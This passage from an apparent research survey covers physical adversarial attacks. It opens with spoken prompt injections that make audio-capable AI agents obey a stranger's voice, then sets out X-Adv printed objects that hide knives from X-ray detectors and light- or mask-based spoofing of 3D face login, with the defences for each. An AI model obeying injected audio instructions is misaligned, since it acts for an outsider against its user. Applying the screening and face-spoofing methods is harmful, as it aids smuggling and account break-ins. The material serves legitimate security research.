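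An attacker can also skip the optimisation and say the instruction out loud, which takes far less skill and no knowledge of the model. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Piggybacking on Perception*, laid spoken instructions over a user's speech and tested 11 models that can act on audio. The attacks included ultrasound and distorted voices, as well as audible speech that was very fast, in a dialect or in a foreign language. Google's Gemini 3 Pro followed the attacker's instruction 69.1% of the time on average. The models used simulated tools in a test environment, and the researchers caution that a real product might not carry out the same actions.

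Liu, Li and colleagues point out that a bystander may notice a plain synthetic voice, and that it can get lost among other sounds. But being noticed matters only if somebody is in the room and understands what is happening. Criminals already use cloned voices to deceive people, and here the voice has to deceive only the software.

A model that follows a stranger's audible instructions has recognised the words correctly but accepted them from the wrong person, so this is not an adversarial example in the sense used for altered songs. To address this fault, Liu, Li and colleagues propose a defence that separates overlapping voices and checks whether the instructions come from the same speaker. It detected up to 96% of attacks but raised more false alarms where many people were talking.

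Asking the user to confirm before a tool does anything consequential would work against every attack described here. Voxtral Mini tends to do this, which probably explains its lower rate in the email test. Because an attacker who can play a command can also play "yes", the user would have to confirm by some means other than sound, such as a tap on a screen.

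## X-ray screening of baggage

Traditionally, a human screener looked at every X-ray image of baggage. Software now examines some of these images too, and aviation authorities have begun to allow or try out checkpoints where a person sees only the images that the software flags. If the software missed a knife at such a checkpoint, no screener would look at the image.

X-Adv, the best-documented attack on X-ray baggage screening, uses small 3D-printed objects whose shape causes the detection software to make errors. Paint and stickers are no use to an attacker because they hardly show up in an X-ray image.

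### How a scanner forms its image

A scanner sends a beam of X-rays through the bag and measures how much comes out on the other side. Each thin slice of material removes a fixed share of whatever beam reaches it. For a slice of thickness Δx, the change in the beam's intensity I is

ΔI / I = −μ · Δx

where μ is the attenuation coefficient. It depends on the material's density and chemical elements, and on the energy of the beam. Adding up the slices over a thickness x gives

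I = I₀ · exp(−μx)

where I₀ is the intensity before the beam enters the bag. The product μx is the optical depth, and exp(−μx) is the transmission, the share of the beam that gets through. If the beam crosses two objects, their optical depths add up, so their transmissions multiply:

I = I₀ · exp(−(μ₁x₁ + μ₂x₂)) = I₀ · exp(−μ₁x₁) · exp(−μ₂x₂)

In a hypothetical example, a bag holds a book of optical depth 0.5 and a blade of optical depth 1.2, and the image records brightness from 0 to 255.

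| What the beam crosses | Optical depth | Transmission | Brightness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 0 | 1 | 255 |
| Book | 0.5 | 0.607 | 154.7 |
| Blade | 1.2 | 0.301 | 76.8 |
| Book and blade | 1.7 | 0.183 | 46.6 |
| Book, blade and a coat of paint | 1.705 | 0.182 | 46.4 |

The result is the same whether the blade lies above the book or below it. The paint, whatever its colour, changes the brightness by only a fifth of one step, so it doesn't show in the image. The picture on the book's cover is invisible for the same reason. The blade's outline remains visible because the brightness drops from about 155 to 47 at its edge. The blade's thickness also affects the image, since a blade half as thick would have an optical depth of 0.6.

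Artificial scans used to train a detector have to follow the same rule. *OneFocus* (Wen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) points out that Mixup, a common way of blending photographs, gives physically wrong results for X-rays because it adds pixel values. Adding the book and the blade would give a brightness of 231, brighter than the book alone, although a second object can only darken the image.

The colours on a screener's monitor are false colours that stand for kinds of material. A single measurement can't separate material from thickness, because a thin piece of metal and a thick block of plastic may let the same share of the beam through. Many scanners therefore measure at two beam energies and compare the optical depths:

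(μ_low · x) / (μ_high · x) = μ_low / μ_high

The thickness x cancels out, leaving a ratio that differs between materials. Software then uses this ratio to look up a colour, as Cani, Diou and colleagues (2025) describe in *Illicit object detection in X-ray imaging using deep learning techniques*. In the usual scheme, plastics and clothes appear orange, metals blue and mixtures green.

Cani and colleagues report that most scanners in use produce a flat image from a single direction. A computed tomography (CT) scanner combines views from many directions into a three-dimensional image, which separates objects that would overlap in a flat one. CT is becoming more common at airports. The US Transportation Security Administration (TSA) had 1,162 CT scanners at 296 airports by 6 July 2026, according to Afar's *TSA's New Security Scanners Could Mean Stricter Carry-On Size Limits*.

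### Who looks at the image, and who opens the bag

Automated prohibited items detection software searches scans for knives, guns and similar objects. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2023/566* (2023) sets out how EU airports may use it on cabin baggage. A screener must view every image from ordinary X-ray equipment, but the software may analyse images in place of a screener if they come from an explosive detection system, a more capable class of scanner. A screener must resolve any alarm the software raises.

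On 28 July 2026, the European Civil Aviation Conference, which tests security equipment, listed qualifying systems from only two developers, SeeTrue and Smiths Detection (ECAC, 2026). The scanners listed for these systems are all CT machines. Both systems meet Standard 1, one of the three standards in the regulation.

Frankfurt Airport uses such software on more than 50 CT scanners across all its terminals. Fraport, the airport's operator, describes the software in *AI for Monitoring Aviation Security* as an aid to staff, who make the final decision about each item it finds. Smiths Detection (2026) goes further and advertises "alarm-only viewing", in which operators skip the routine review of images and look only at bags that need attention. Maastricht Aachen Airport has also used AI-driven screening for hold baggage since 1 July (Passenger Terminal Today, *Maastricht Aachen Airport becomes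 first in the world to operate AI-driven CT*, 2026).

North American authorities are at an earlier stage with alarm-only viewing. The TSA demonstrated it at Nashville's airport in June, according to SeeTrue (2026), whose software the agency used. In July SeeTrue (2026) announced TSA certification and installations in some lanes for pre-vetted passengers in World Cup host cities. *Beyond the Checkpoint* (2026), from Canada's screening authority, CATSA, reports that the agency has tested alarm-only viewing at a test facility and plans an airport trial.

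ICAO's *U.S. Transportation Security Administration Use Cases for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2026), which the United States presented at a regional meeting of civil aviation directors, explains the appeal of automated detection, which lets officers concentrate on the bags that set off an alarm while leaving complex or ambiguous cases to people. If the system misses a knife, however, there is no alarm, so the bag is not referred to an officer as an ambiguous case.

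In all these arrangements the software raises alarms and people open bags, so a false alarm leads to a search and a delay of a few minutes. If the software misses a knife, a screener who views every image may still spot it. Where screeners view only the images that raise an alarm, the bag goes through unless some other check stops it.

Explosives are a partly separate problem. The European Commission requires explosive detection systems to recognise a dangerous substance whatever its shape, position or orientation, and to raise an alarm at anything that prevents them from detecting it. Detecting knives and guns depends much more on shape. Velayudhan, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) note in *STING-BEE* that research on such detectors relies mainly on the shape and structure of the items, and X-Adv exploits this reliance.

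### An object built to confuse the detector

Liu, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *X-Adv*, a paper from the USENIX Security conference, studied an attacker who packs small printed metal objects along with a prohibited item. The attacker solves

minimise over P and C: M( f( R(x₁, …, xₘ, x_adv) ), y )

- x₁ to xₘ are the ordinary contents of the bag, including the prohibited item.
- x_adv is the added object, with shape P and position C.
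- R is the scanner, which turns the contents into an image.
- f is the detector, which draws labelled boxes on that image.
- y is the correct answer, and M measures how well the detector's boxes match it.

An attacker who knows the detector can compute how its loss would change if a pixel became darker, but can't learn from a real scanner how each pixel would change if the object bulged slightly on one side. Liu and colleagues therefore built a simulated scanner. They scanned samples of known material and thickness, and fitted smooth curves that predict colour from thickness. To add an object to an existing scan, they multiplied the scan by the object's simulated image, following the rule for overlapping objects.

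Because every step is smooth, the gradient passes all the way back to the object's surface:

∂L/∂P = ∂L/∂I · ∂I/∂d · ∂d/∂P

The first factor measures how the pixels I affect the detector's loss L, the second how the object's thickness d affects the pixels, and the third how the shape affects the thickness. The program starts from a plain round object and, at each step, moves points on its surface slightly in the direction that makes the detector do worse.

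Position is harder to improve by small steps because the contents of a bag can change abruptly from one spot to the next. Liu and colleagues therefore used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. A second network proposes positions, tests them on the surrogate detector, and learns to favor those that worsen the detector's performance most. The researchers ruled out covering the prohibited item, since hiding an object behind metal would not be an adversarial example.

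The position search starts from an X-ray image of the bag. A traveller does not normally have one, and the contents may shift on the way to the checkpoint.

### What the detection score counts

Researchers grade these detectors by mean average precision (mAP), a score from 0 to 100. A box counts as correct if it has the right label and the area it shares with the true box is at least half the total area the two boxes cover. Precision is the share of the detector's boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of real items it finds. Lowering the confidence a box needs to be included usually raises recall and lowers precision. Average precision is the area under the curve of precision against recall for one kind of item, and mAP is its average over all kinds.

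Two detectors with the same average precision can perform very differently at a checkpoint. Suppose a test contains four knives. One detector finds only two of them and raises no false alarms. Its precision is 100% up to a recall of 50%, so its average precision is 50. Another detector finds all four but ranks a false box just above each correct one in confidence. Its precision is 50% each time it finds another knife, so it also scores 50. The first detector lets half the knives through, while the second misses none but leads staff to open some bags unnecessarily.

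Liu and colleagues ran most of their main tests on OPIXray, a public collection of 8,885 artificially composed scans in which all five kinds of prohibited item are knives or scissors. An attack that makes the detector call a folding knife a utility knife also lowers the mAP, but the bag would still set off an alarm.

### Results on image files

Liu and colleagues attacked four detectors with full knowledge of each. SSD and Faster R-CNN are general-purpose designs, while DOAM and LIM were made for X-ray scans. As a control, they also added plain, unoptimised objects.

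| Detector | Unaltered scans | Plain objects added | X-Adv objects added |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SSD | 72.23 | 61.46 | 19.20 |
| Faster R-CNN | 64.92 | 53.05 | 23.33 |
| DOAM | 74.02 | 67.79 | 23.05 |
| LIM | 73.07 | 66.44 | 22.46 |

Plain objects lowered the detectors' scores by 6 to 12 points, so clutter explains only a small part of the attack's effect. The learned position accounts for some of the rest. The attack lowered DOAM's score to 38.11 with random positions around the item and to 23.05 with learned ones.

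The attack was weaker on HiXray, a collection of airport scans containing items such as laptops, phones and power banks, where it lowered DOAM's score from 63.43 to 38.96. Laptop detection hardly declined, probably because laptops are far larger than the added objects, so the detector still has plenty to recognise.

An attacker at a checkpoint would not know which detector was in use and would have to rely on transfer, where an object built against one detector also fools another. Objects built against DOAM reduced the other three detectors' scores on OPIXray to between 28.69 and 40.00. Transfer was weakest from Faster R-CNN to DOAM, which still scored 55.12. These are strong results for transfer, but all four detectors use the same image network, VGG-16, so they probably share many of its weaknesses. A vendor's system may have little in common with VGG-16, and the objects may transfer less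 well to it.

The attack also worked on items it had not been designed for. Objects optimised on HiXray, which contains no knives, reduced DOAM's score on the blades in OPIXray to 29.40.

### Printed objects in a real scanner

For the physical test, Liu and colleagues printed 16 metal objects, packed them in boxes with items borrowed from staff and students, and collected 80 scans from a commercial scanner of a type common at stations and airports. They had designed the objects to fool one DOAM detector, and tested them on newly trained versions of DOAM, Faster R-CNN and LIM.

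They tried three ways of placing the objects: in the best position the program had found, with small random shifts and rotations from there, and anywhere in the case.

| Detector | No added objects | Best position | Small shifts | Random placement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DOAM | 91.35 | 33.16 | 50.97 | 76.17 |
| Faster R-CNN | 95.35 | 24.67 | 57.38 | 75.57 |
| LIM | 96.20 | 29.46 | 51.38 | 77.26 |

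In the best position, the printed objects worked about as well as the simulated ones, which cut DOAM's score to 30.28 on the same 80 images. The simulated scanner was therefore accurate enough for this attack, even though Liu and colleagues fitted it to a different model of scanner from the one used in the test.

However, the attack depends heavily on position. With DOAM, it lowered the detection score by 58 points at the best position, 40 after small shifts and 15 with random placement. Part of this loss may arise because the program optimised each object for chosen positions, whereas expectation over transformation optimises for an average over many. Some of the 15 points may be due to clutter rather than the attack, but the control with plain objects covered only image files, so the two effects cannot be separated. The objects also worked less well on kinds of item they had not been built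 for, leaving the detector with a score of 45.52 instead of 33.16.

The 80 scans cover four kinds of blade, with about 20 scans of each. The differences between kinds were large. At the best position, DOAM's score was 66.33 for one kind and 3.46 for another.

Liu and colleagues write in their introduction that they successfully attacked a commercial X-ray security inspection system. They used a commercial scanner but could not use the vendor's detection software, which is a trade secret. Instead, they ran the images through detectors they had trained on 4,537 scans of similar boxes. They therefore tested the attack on a substitute for the product's detection component, not on the complete commercial system.

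### Missed items matter more than the score

The main version of X-Adv is untargeted, so it pushes the detector towards any wrong answer. Liu and colleagues found that this produces many high-confidence false boxes. These lower the mAP, but at a checkpoint they would draw attention to the bag, which a smuggler wants to avoid.

They therefore tested a targeted version, which pushes the detector to treat everything in the bag as background. This attack is weaker by the usual measure, reducing DOAM's mAP on OPIXray only to 38.82, compared with 23.05 for the untargeted version. But the detector missed 28% more items (1,632 instead of 1,274) and raised fewer false alarms, so the targeted attack would be more dangerous at an airport.

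In these counts, Liu and colleagues treated an item as missed if the detector did not report it with a confidence of at least 0.8. A checkpoint that used a lower threshold would catch some of those items but would also raise more false alarms. The counts also come from tests on image files, with a detector that the attackers knew completely. The published results for the printed objects are mAP scores, which do not show how many of the 80 bags would have passed without an alarm.

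### Defences

Two of the defences that Liu and colleagues tested change the detector's training. One adds simple coloured patches at random to the training scans, so that the detector gets used to odd shapes. The other, adversarial training, trains the detector on scans that contain X-Adv objects other than those used in the test.

| Training | Image files, unaltered | Image files, attacked | Real scans, unaltered | Real scans, attacked |
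| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 74.02 | 23.05 | 91.35 | 33.16 |
| Random patches | 73.94 | 46.69 | 90.57 | 51.16 |
| X-Adv objects | 73.49 | 53.47 | 91.12 | 59.15 |

On image files, the researchers applied adversarial training to the SSD detector, which had scored 19.20 under attack without it. Both methods recover much of the performance lost under attack and cause almost no loss on normal bags, which is unusual because adversarial training often makes a model worse on ordinary inputs. The best defence still leaves a gap of 20 points on image files and 32 on real scans. Adversarial training with faint noise spread over the whole image, the standard method for photographs, gave little protection against solid objects.

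The third defence is a separate classifier that sorts scans into those with and without adversarial objects. Liu and colleagues trained it on objects made by an older method and tested it on X-Adv. The classifier was right 57% to 63% of the time on OPIXray and 75% to 77% on HiXray, and they concluded that it fails to generalise.

The classifier may be more useful than its 57% accuracy suggests. The paper also reports an area under the ROC curve between 96.5% and 98.9%, which is the chance that the classifier gives a randomly chosen adversarial scan a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. Since it ranks scans this well, its low accuracy probably comes from a badly placed cut-off. An operator might fix much of the problem by resetting the cut-off with a few example scans, although an attacker who knew about the classifier could try to fool it as well.

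Liu and colleagues sent their results and countermeasures to two providers of X-ray security equipment and to a user at an airport checkpoint. They also published their test scans so other developers can evaluate their own detectors against the attack.

### Later work and the human inspector

X-Adv remains the standard reference. *CRaFT-XDet* (2026), a detector paper from November, cites it as evidence that the best detectors are still vulnerable to carefully designed objects. Cani and colleagues list its scans among public datasets but compare ten detectors on six others. Neither paper repeats the attack, so the physical result still rests on one group's 16 objects and 80 scans.

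Velayudhan and colleagues note that detectors struggle with scans from other vendors' machines, because hardware and image processing vary. This variation could weaken an attack designed around one vendor's colours, but it could also mean that a detector is already unreliable on an unfamiliar machine before anyone attacks it.

Liu and colleagues thought that smuggling a prohibited item through would still be difficult because human inspectors help to check luggage, and they advised the airport checkpoint to keep employing them. Their view was reasonable in 2023, and it still holds wherever a person views every image. Wen and colleagues write that most checkpoints still rely heavily on human operators. Velayudhan and colleagues add that tired or hurried screeners make mistakes, so human inspection is imperfect too.

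With alarm-only viewing, no inspector sees the bags on which an attack has succeeded. However, the approved European systems use CT scanners, while X-Adv targeted flat images. In a three-dimensional image, a metal object beside a knife stays separate from it, and its outline does not depend on how the bag lies. That should make the attack harder, but a CT detector is also a neural network and may have weaknesses of its own.

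CT may offer some protection, but not every scanner that could get detection software uses CT. CATSA has been collecting data at Toronto Pearson with detection software on a multi-view X-ray machine, which takes flat images from several directions. An object designed for one view would also have to fool the software in the others, a harder test than any in the X-Adv experiments.

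## Face recognition with structured light

A depth camera records the shape of a face as well as its appearance. Many face-login systems use one to stop people from logging in by holding up a photograph. In the most common type, structured light, a projector casts a known pattern onto the face and a camera photographs it from slightly to one side. Software then works out the shape of the face from how the pattern bends. Because the light is part of the measurement, an attacker can try to change the measured shape by changing the light.

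### From brightness to depth

Some scanners project dots and others project stripes. In the stripe method, called phase shifting, the brightness of the stripes rises and falls smoothly, like a wave. The projector shows the stripes N times, moving them sideways by an equal fraction of a stripe each time. A camera pixel aimed at one spot of skin therefore records N brightness values:

I_n = A + B · cos(φ − 2πn/N), for n = 0, 1, …, N − 1

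- A is the steady light on the spot, for example from a lamp in the room.
- B is how strongly the spot reflects the stripes.
- φ is the phase, the spot's position within its stripe, as an angle from 0° to 360°.

The software recovers the phase with

tan φ = Σ I_n · sin(2πn/N) / Σ I_n · cos(2πn/N)

With four images, the sines are 0, 1, 0 and −1 and the cosines are 1, 0, −1 and 0, so the formula becomes

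tan φ = (I₁ − I₃) / (I₀ − I₂)

The subtractions remove A and the division removes B, so steady room light and skin colour make no difference.

For example, if a spot's brightness in the four images is 170, 170, 70 and 70, then tan φ = 100/100 = 1 and φ is 45°, an eighth of a stripe. If the projector's picture has 1,600 columns and 20 stripes, each stripe is 80 columns wide and the spot lies 10 columns into its stripe. A few extra black-and-white patterns identify the spot's stripe. If that stripe starts at column 720, then column 730 lit the spot.

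The projector, the camera and the spot form a triangle, which gives the depth. Wu, Cheng and colleagues, who attacked such cameras in *DepthFake* (2023), give the formula for a dot, and it has the same form for a stripe:

d = d_ref · L · f / (L · f − d_ref · Δu)

Here d_ref is the distance to a flat reference board, L is the distance between the projector and the camera, and f is the projector's focal length in columns. Δu is the difference in columns between this reading and the one the board would give. If the board is 1,000 mm away and would give a reading of 720, L is 200 mm and f is 2,000 columns, then Δu is 10 and the spot is 1,025.6 mm away.

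The table shows what happens to this point if somebody adds a little light:

| | The four brightness values | Phase | Column | Depth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Normal light | 170, 170, 70, 70 | 45° | 730 | 1,025.6 mm |
| 20 units added to the second image | 170, 190, 70, 70 | 50.2° | 731.2 | 1,028.7 mm |
| 20 units added to every image | 190, 190, 90, 90 | 45° | 730 | 1,025.6 mm |

Extra light in one image moves the point back by 3 mm, a large shift on a face whose nose stands out by only a few centimetres. The same light in all four images has no effect, so an attacker has to change the light from one image to the next, in step with the scanner, to fool this kind of system.

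### Why a photograph fails

Wu and colleagues describe three steps in a face login. The software finds a face in the picture, checks that it belongs to a live person (the liveness check), and compares it with the user's stored face. In an active liveness check, the person has to blink or nod, while a passive one uses a single capture, which suits phones and door locks.

Liveness checks that rely on an ordinary camera have a poor record. In 2016, researchers at the University of North Carolina built textured 3D models of people's faces from photographs those people had shared on social media, then used the models with virtual-reality systems to get past modern face logins (SecurityWeek, *Researchers Bypass Modern Face Authentication Systems*).

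Depth sensing seemed to stop photographs from fooling face recognition, because a depth camera measures a photograph as a flat sheet. When Apple launched Face ID, its face login for phones, Popular Science explained in *Apple's new Face ID system uses a sensing strategy that dates back decades* that projected dots look different on flat and curved surfaces. Apple's Phil Schiller said that the company had also worked with Hollywood mask makers to guard against masks. Apple's *About Face ID advanced technology* still describes depth as information that "isn't found in print or 2D digital photographs".

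Measuring depth should also protect against stickers that fool ordinary cameras, because colour cancels out of the formula above. An attacker could 3D-print an object instead, but the changes to its shape must stay on or next to its surface.

### Two ways to light a face wrongly

Li, Li and colleagues attacked face recognition through the structured light used to scan the face in *Physical-World Optical Adversarial Attacks on 3D Face Recognition*, presented at the 2023 CVPR computer-vision conference. They targeted neural networks that recognise people from a point cloud, a 3D shape stored as a set of points in space, and they knew the networks' internals.

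The first attack, the phase-shifting attack, changes the scanner's own stripes. Li and colleagues solved roughly

minimise over φ′: E_T [ L( M( N( T( h(φ′) ) ) ) ) ] + λ · Σ S · |φ′ − φ|

- φ is the map of correct phases over the whole face and φ′ the altered map.
- h turns a phase map into a point cloud.
- T rotates and shifts the cloud at random, as if the head had moved, and E_T is the average over many such movements.
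- N thins out and rescales the points, as a real system does before recognition.
- M is the recogniser, and L is small when it gives the answer the attacker wants.
- S makes changes costlier where people are more likely to notice them, such as the flat, central parts of the face, and λ sets the overall price of a change.

This applies expectation over transformation to head movements instead of camera angles. Real scanners match whole columns, and rounding to whole numbers gives no useful gradient, so Li and colleagues optimised the smooth phase map and rounded to columns at the end. They also let points move only towards or away from the camera, because a point that moved sideways would shift into another pixel and spoil the reconstruction. The program then calculates the stripes that would produce the altered phases.

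An outsider usually cannot do this because it requires controlling the projector inside the victim's scanner, as Li and colleagues say in their conference slides. Their second attack, phase superposition, instead uses another projector to add light to the face. It targets a different way of measuring depth, in which a neural network estimates the phase from one striped image. That choice makes sense because, as the arithmetic above shows, a fixed extra pattern cancels out when a scanner compares several shifted images, but a network with a single image cannot make that comparison.

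To compute the extra light, the program has to predict how it will look on skin. Li and colleagues used the Lambertian model, a standard description of matt surfaces:

I = a · n · (s₁ + s₂)

The brightness I of a spot depends on its reflectance a, the direction n in which the surface faces, and the light s₁ and s₂ arriving from the two projectors. The model takes the dot product of n and the incoming light, so light that strikes the skin at 60° from head-on contributes half as much brightness as it would head-on. A separate network estimates a and n from a picture of the face. The model is a simplification because skin is translucent, so some light enters it and comes out elsewhere.

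### What the success rates measure

Dodging means not being recognised as oneself, and impersonation means being recognised as a chosen other person, whom Li and colleagues picked at random. They tested five recognisers:

| Recogniser | Dodging | Impersonation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| PointNet | 95% | 62% |
| PointNet++, single-scale | 93% | 37% |
| PointNet++, multi-scale | 99% | 26% |
| DGCNN | 96% | 55% |
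| CurveNet | 97% | 57% |

Li and colleagues report averages of 95% for dodging and 47% for impersonation. Both are simulation results for the phase-shifting attack, which an outsider usually can't carry out.

The new attack's success rates are also close to those of older attacks on point clouds. The best older method averaged 92% for dodging and 44% for impersonation, and three of the four older methods beat the new one at impersonation on both versions of PointNet++. The new attack's main advantage is that it distorts the face less. Its average error in the reconstructed shape was less than a third of the best older method's for dodging and less than half for impersonation.

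Simulating head movements made the attack more robust. The simulation, the rescaling step and the restriction on how points move together raised impersonation rates by 20% to 34%, depending on the recogniser.

The attack was much weaker against recognisers that the attackers did not know. When Li and colleagues built dodging attacks on one model and tried them on another, the success rate ranged from 17% to 54% across the 20 pairings and averaged 32%. The older method averaged 18%.

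For the physical tests, Li and colleagues built a scanner from an industrial camera and home projectors. A version of the paper posted in November 2022 showed the physical results only as pictures. The published version adds one sentence with success rates for ten people, 90% for dodging and 40% for impersonation, the same for both attacks. The 40% is the most relevant number in the paper for an intruder because it covers the attack with a second projector. But four successes in ten are compatible with a true rate from about 12% to 74%.

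The recognisers were also easier to fool than a phone, because they had to name somebody from a fixed list. Any shift in the point cloud that crossed a decision boundary therefore produced another person's name. A phone compares a face with its owner's and stays locked unless the match is good enough, so dodging is useless to a thief with a stolen phone. It would help somebody avoid being identified, and *Face De-Identification* (2026), a survey of ways to hide one's identity from face recognition, includes Li's attack for that purpose.

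### How Face ID differs

Li and colleagues mention the iPhone as a product that uses structured light, and conclude that their attacks can deceive real-world systems. They did not test a phone. Apple publishes a fair amount about how Face ID works, mainly in *Biometric security*, and it differs from their scanner in nearly every respect:

| | Li and colleagues' scanner | Face ID, according to Apple |
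| --- | --- | --- |
| Pattern | Stripes from home projectors | Thousands of infrared dots, in a random pattern specific to the device |
| Distance | About 1.5 m | 25 to 50 cm |
| Data for recognition | Point cloud | Depth map and infrared image |
| Order of capture | Fixed | Random sequence of flat images and depth maps |
| Check for fakes | None described | Separate neural network that looks for photos and masks |
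| Attention | No check | Eyes open and directed at the device |
| Limit on tries | None described | Passcode after five failures |

An attacker who shone extra light on a face would have to make the depth map and the infrared image consistent with each other, without knowing which capture came next. This is much harder than the problem Li and colleagues solved, although Apple's description cannot replace an independent test.

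The attention check turns off when the user activates VoiceOver, Apple's screen reader for blind people, and users can also turn it off separately. Apple puts the chance that a random person could unlock someone else's phone at less than one in a million, but that figure is for people using their own faces. Apple trained the matching networks on over a billion images, according to *Facial matching security*, but does not report how often masks or other forgeries succeed.

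### Printed pieces of a face

Yang, Liu and colleagues did test their attack on products, in *Towards Effective Adversarial Textured 3D Meshes on Physical Face Recognition*, from the same 2023 conference. The attacker wears a 3D-printed partial mask that covers, for example, the eyes and nose. Its shape and colouring push the recogniser towards identifying the wearer as the victim, and because it has depth, it can get past checks that would stop a flat patch.

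The recogniser turns each face picture x into a list of numbers f(x) and compares two faces by the angle between their lists:

J = ⟨f(x_a), f(x_b)⟩ / (‖f(x_a)‖ · ‖f(x_b)‖)

If J exceeds a threshold, the system treats the two pictures as showing the same person. The attacker adjusts the printed piece to raise J between a picture of the attacker wearing it and a picture of the victim.

A printed face has thousands of surface points, and moving each one freely tends to produce jagged shapes that fool only the surrogate model. Yang and colleagues instead used a morphable model, which describes any face as an average face plus a weighted sum of typical variations. They started from the victim's own face and searched over the model's 224 weights (80 for identity, 64 for expression and 80 for colouring), so the result always looks like a face.

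Attacks transferred better to a commercial face recognition service when their shapes were made with a morphable model. In a test on image files, attacks covering the eyes and nose were built against one known face recognition model and then sent to the service. Flat patterns succeeded 43% of the time, printable shapes made without the morphable model 71%, and shapes made with it 88.5%.

They then printed pieces for 50 pairs of attacker and victim. Without the pieces, the attackers' average similarity scores with their victims were 8.5 to 24 out of 100 on three commercial recognition services, from Amazon, Face++ and Tencent. With the pieces on, the average scores rose to between 75 and 84. Four commercial anti-spoofing services accepted 41 to 48 of the 50 as genuine faces. One of these services is called FaceID but is not Apple's product. The researchers sent pictures to all seven services,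 so these tests involved no depth camera.

The last test used two popular phones and two access-control systems, each with several sensors. Yang and colleagues did not name the makers. The printed pieces succeeded for 23 of 50 pairs on one device and for 6, 7 and 3 of 10 pairs on the other three, a total of 39 of 80. These are system-level results, since the attack had to pass the sensor, the liveness check and the face comparison. *Adversarial Camouflage* (2026) points out that the method requires specialised printing and a precise fit to the wearer's face.

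Yang and colleagues do not report how well a plain copy of the victim's features works on the same devices, so it is unclear how much the optimisation contributes. A later experiment suggests that plain copies often work. In *UiAs*, Chen, Lyu and colleagues (2026) had people wear realistic 3D masks of enrolled users and try to unlock phones and tablets from four unnamed makers. With 30 attempts per device, the success rates were 63%, 83%, 37% and 73%, an average of 64%. Flat attacks failed on all four makers' devices.

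A faithful mask works by looking like the victim and could fool a person too, so it is not an adversarial example. The attacker needs no knowledge of the recogniser, but cost is more of an obstacle, at about $2,000 per mask. A limit on tries offers little protection. If each try independently had a 37% chance of success, five tries would unlock the device about 90% of the time. In practice, a mask that fails once is probably more likely to fail again, so the true figure would be lower.

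### A photograph with forged depth

*DepthFake* (Wu et al., IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, 2023) shows that a flat photograph can pass a depth check. Wu and colleagues used a neural network to estimate the depth of the victim's face from a single ordinary photo. They then projected infrared dots onto a printed copy, shifting the dots to where they would fall on a real face of that shape. As a result, the depth camera measured a nose and cheekbones on the flat paper.

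The attack has two parts. The false dots are a sensor attack, since a person looking at the resulting depth map would also see a face. The printed photo is an adversarial example. Wu and colleagues altered it slightly so that the liveness software's check of the colour picture would accept it as a live person. To do this, they used only the scores that the software returned.

They tested the liveness software of three companies with a commercial depth camera, using photos of 40 people from public collections and 10 volunteers. They also tried a ready-made access-control kit from the Chinese company Baidu:

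| Product | Depth check alone | Depth and colour checks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tencent Cloud | 73.3% | 55.5% |
| Baidu Cloud | 68.8% | 48.0% |
| 3DiVi | 96.0% | 68.5% |
| Baidu access-control kit | no figure | 61.2% |

The average for the depth check alone is 79.4%. For both checks, the abstract gives 59.4%, but the three companies' figures average 57.3%, which is probably the correct number.

These figures are shares of video frames, with 1,000 frames per person, and a door lock does not work frame by frame in the same way. Wu and colleagues report more than six successful frames in a row on the access-control kit, which might be enough for a product that requires several consistent readings. Once a photo had passed the liveness check, the face comparison accepted it every time, because it used only the colour picture, which did show the victim. Such a product uses depth to help check that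 a face is live but not to identify whose face it is, whereas Face ID uses depth for both.

An attacker at a real door would face further obstacles. Wu and colleagues covered the kit's own dot projector so that its pattern would not mix with theirs, and placed a bulky projector and a large printed photo close to the device. They also needed a camera of the same model to learn its dot pattern in advance. These conditions would be easier to meet at an unattended door than at a guarded one.

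Yan, Wen and colleagues (2024) later reduced the need for a 3D scan of the victim in a different way. In *Fooling 3D Face Recognition with One Single 2D Image*, they use the target system's outputs to recover just enough depth from one photo to defeat the system.

### Infrared ink, reflections and a vendor's reply

Most recent attacks on face recognition with light or infrared do not involve structured light. *ProjAttacker* (Liu et al., 2025) projects computed textures onto faces to fool recognition from ordinary images, using a model of skin that also accounts for diffraction. *Human-Imperceptible Physical Adversarial Attack for NIR Face Recognition Models* (Xie, Wen et al., 2025) attacks recognition from near-infrared images. It uses patches drawn on the skin in infrared-absorbing ink, which appear dark in the images but are not noticeable to people. The physical attack succeeded 82% of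 the time on average, compared with 64% for an earlier method that used printed glasses. It targeted research models and does not alter depth measurements, but it matters to depth systems because some of them, including Face ID, also use an infrared image.

*Ghost Attack* (Fitzsimmons and Czajka, 2026) uses an old stage trick called Pepper's ghost. An angled sheet of glass reflects a picture of the victim's face from a screen so that the camera sees it overlapping the attacker's face. The blend fooled five open face matchers, to varying degrees, and evaded liveness checks. The experiments used faces on a laptop screen in place of living attackers and did not include structured-light hardware. Such hardware would be worth testing, because a depth camera might well measure the attacker's own live face through the glass. A product that compares only colour pictures would then have to detect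 the reflection some other way.

Windows Hello, Microsoft's face login, uses a near-infrared camera by default and does not measure depth. *Red Bleed* (2025) describes how to turn ordinary video of a person into video with a near-infrared face that a Windows Hello camera module accepts. Microsoft's security team confirmed the behaviour, and the researchers expected a public vulnerability notice in June 2025. An optional setting, enhanced anti-spoofing, adds the colour camera and blocks the attack.

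### Changing the pattern, or probing the skin

Wu and colleagues recommend that depth cameras randomise their dot patterns, since most project the same one every time. An attacker would then have to read the current pattern and compute a forgery during the login. Apple's device-specific pattern stops an attacker from learning the pattern from another phone of the same model, but a pattern that changed with every login would be harder to forge. Neither measure helps against a mask, because a mask has the right shape under any pattern.

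Chen and colleagues therefore try to detect living skin by bouncing millimetre radio waves and sound off the face. Simple versions of this method were 93% to 98% accurate on people included in the training data. On strangers, their accuracy fell to between 57% and 62%, barely better than guessing, because the shape of a face affects the echoes more than its material does. Radio and sound respond to shape in similar ways, so Chen and colleagues subtract one signal from the other to leave mostly the effect of the material. This raised accuracy on strangers to 93.25%.

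The remaining errors would still be a nuisance on a phone. If the system erred equally often on live faces and masks, it would refuse the owner in about 7% of attempts, and Apple notes that people often unlock their devices more than a hundred times a day.

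## Misread scenes and wrong manoeuvres in automated vehicles

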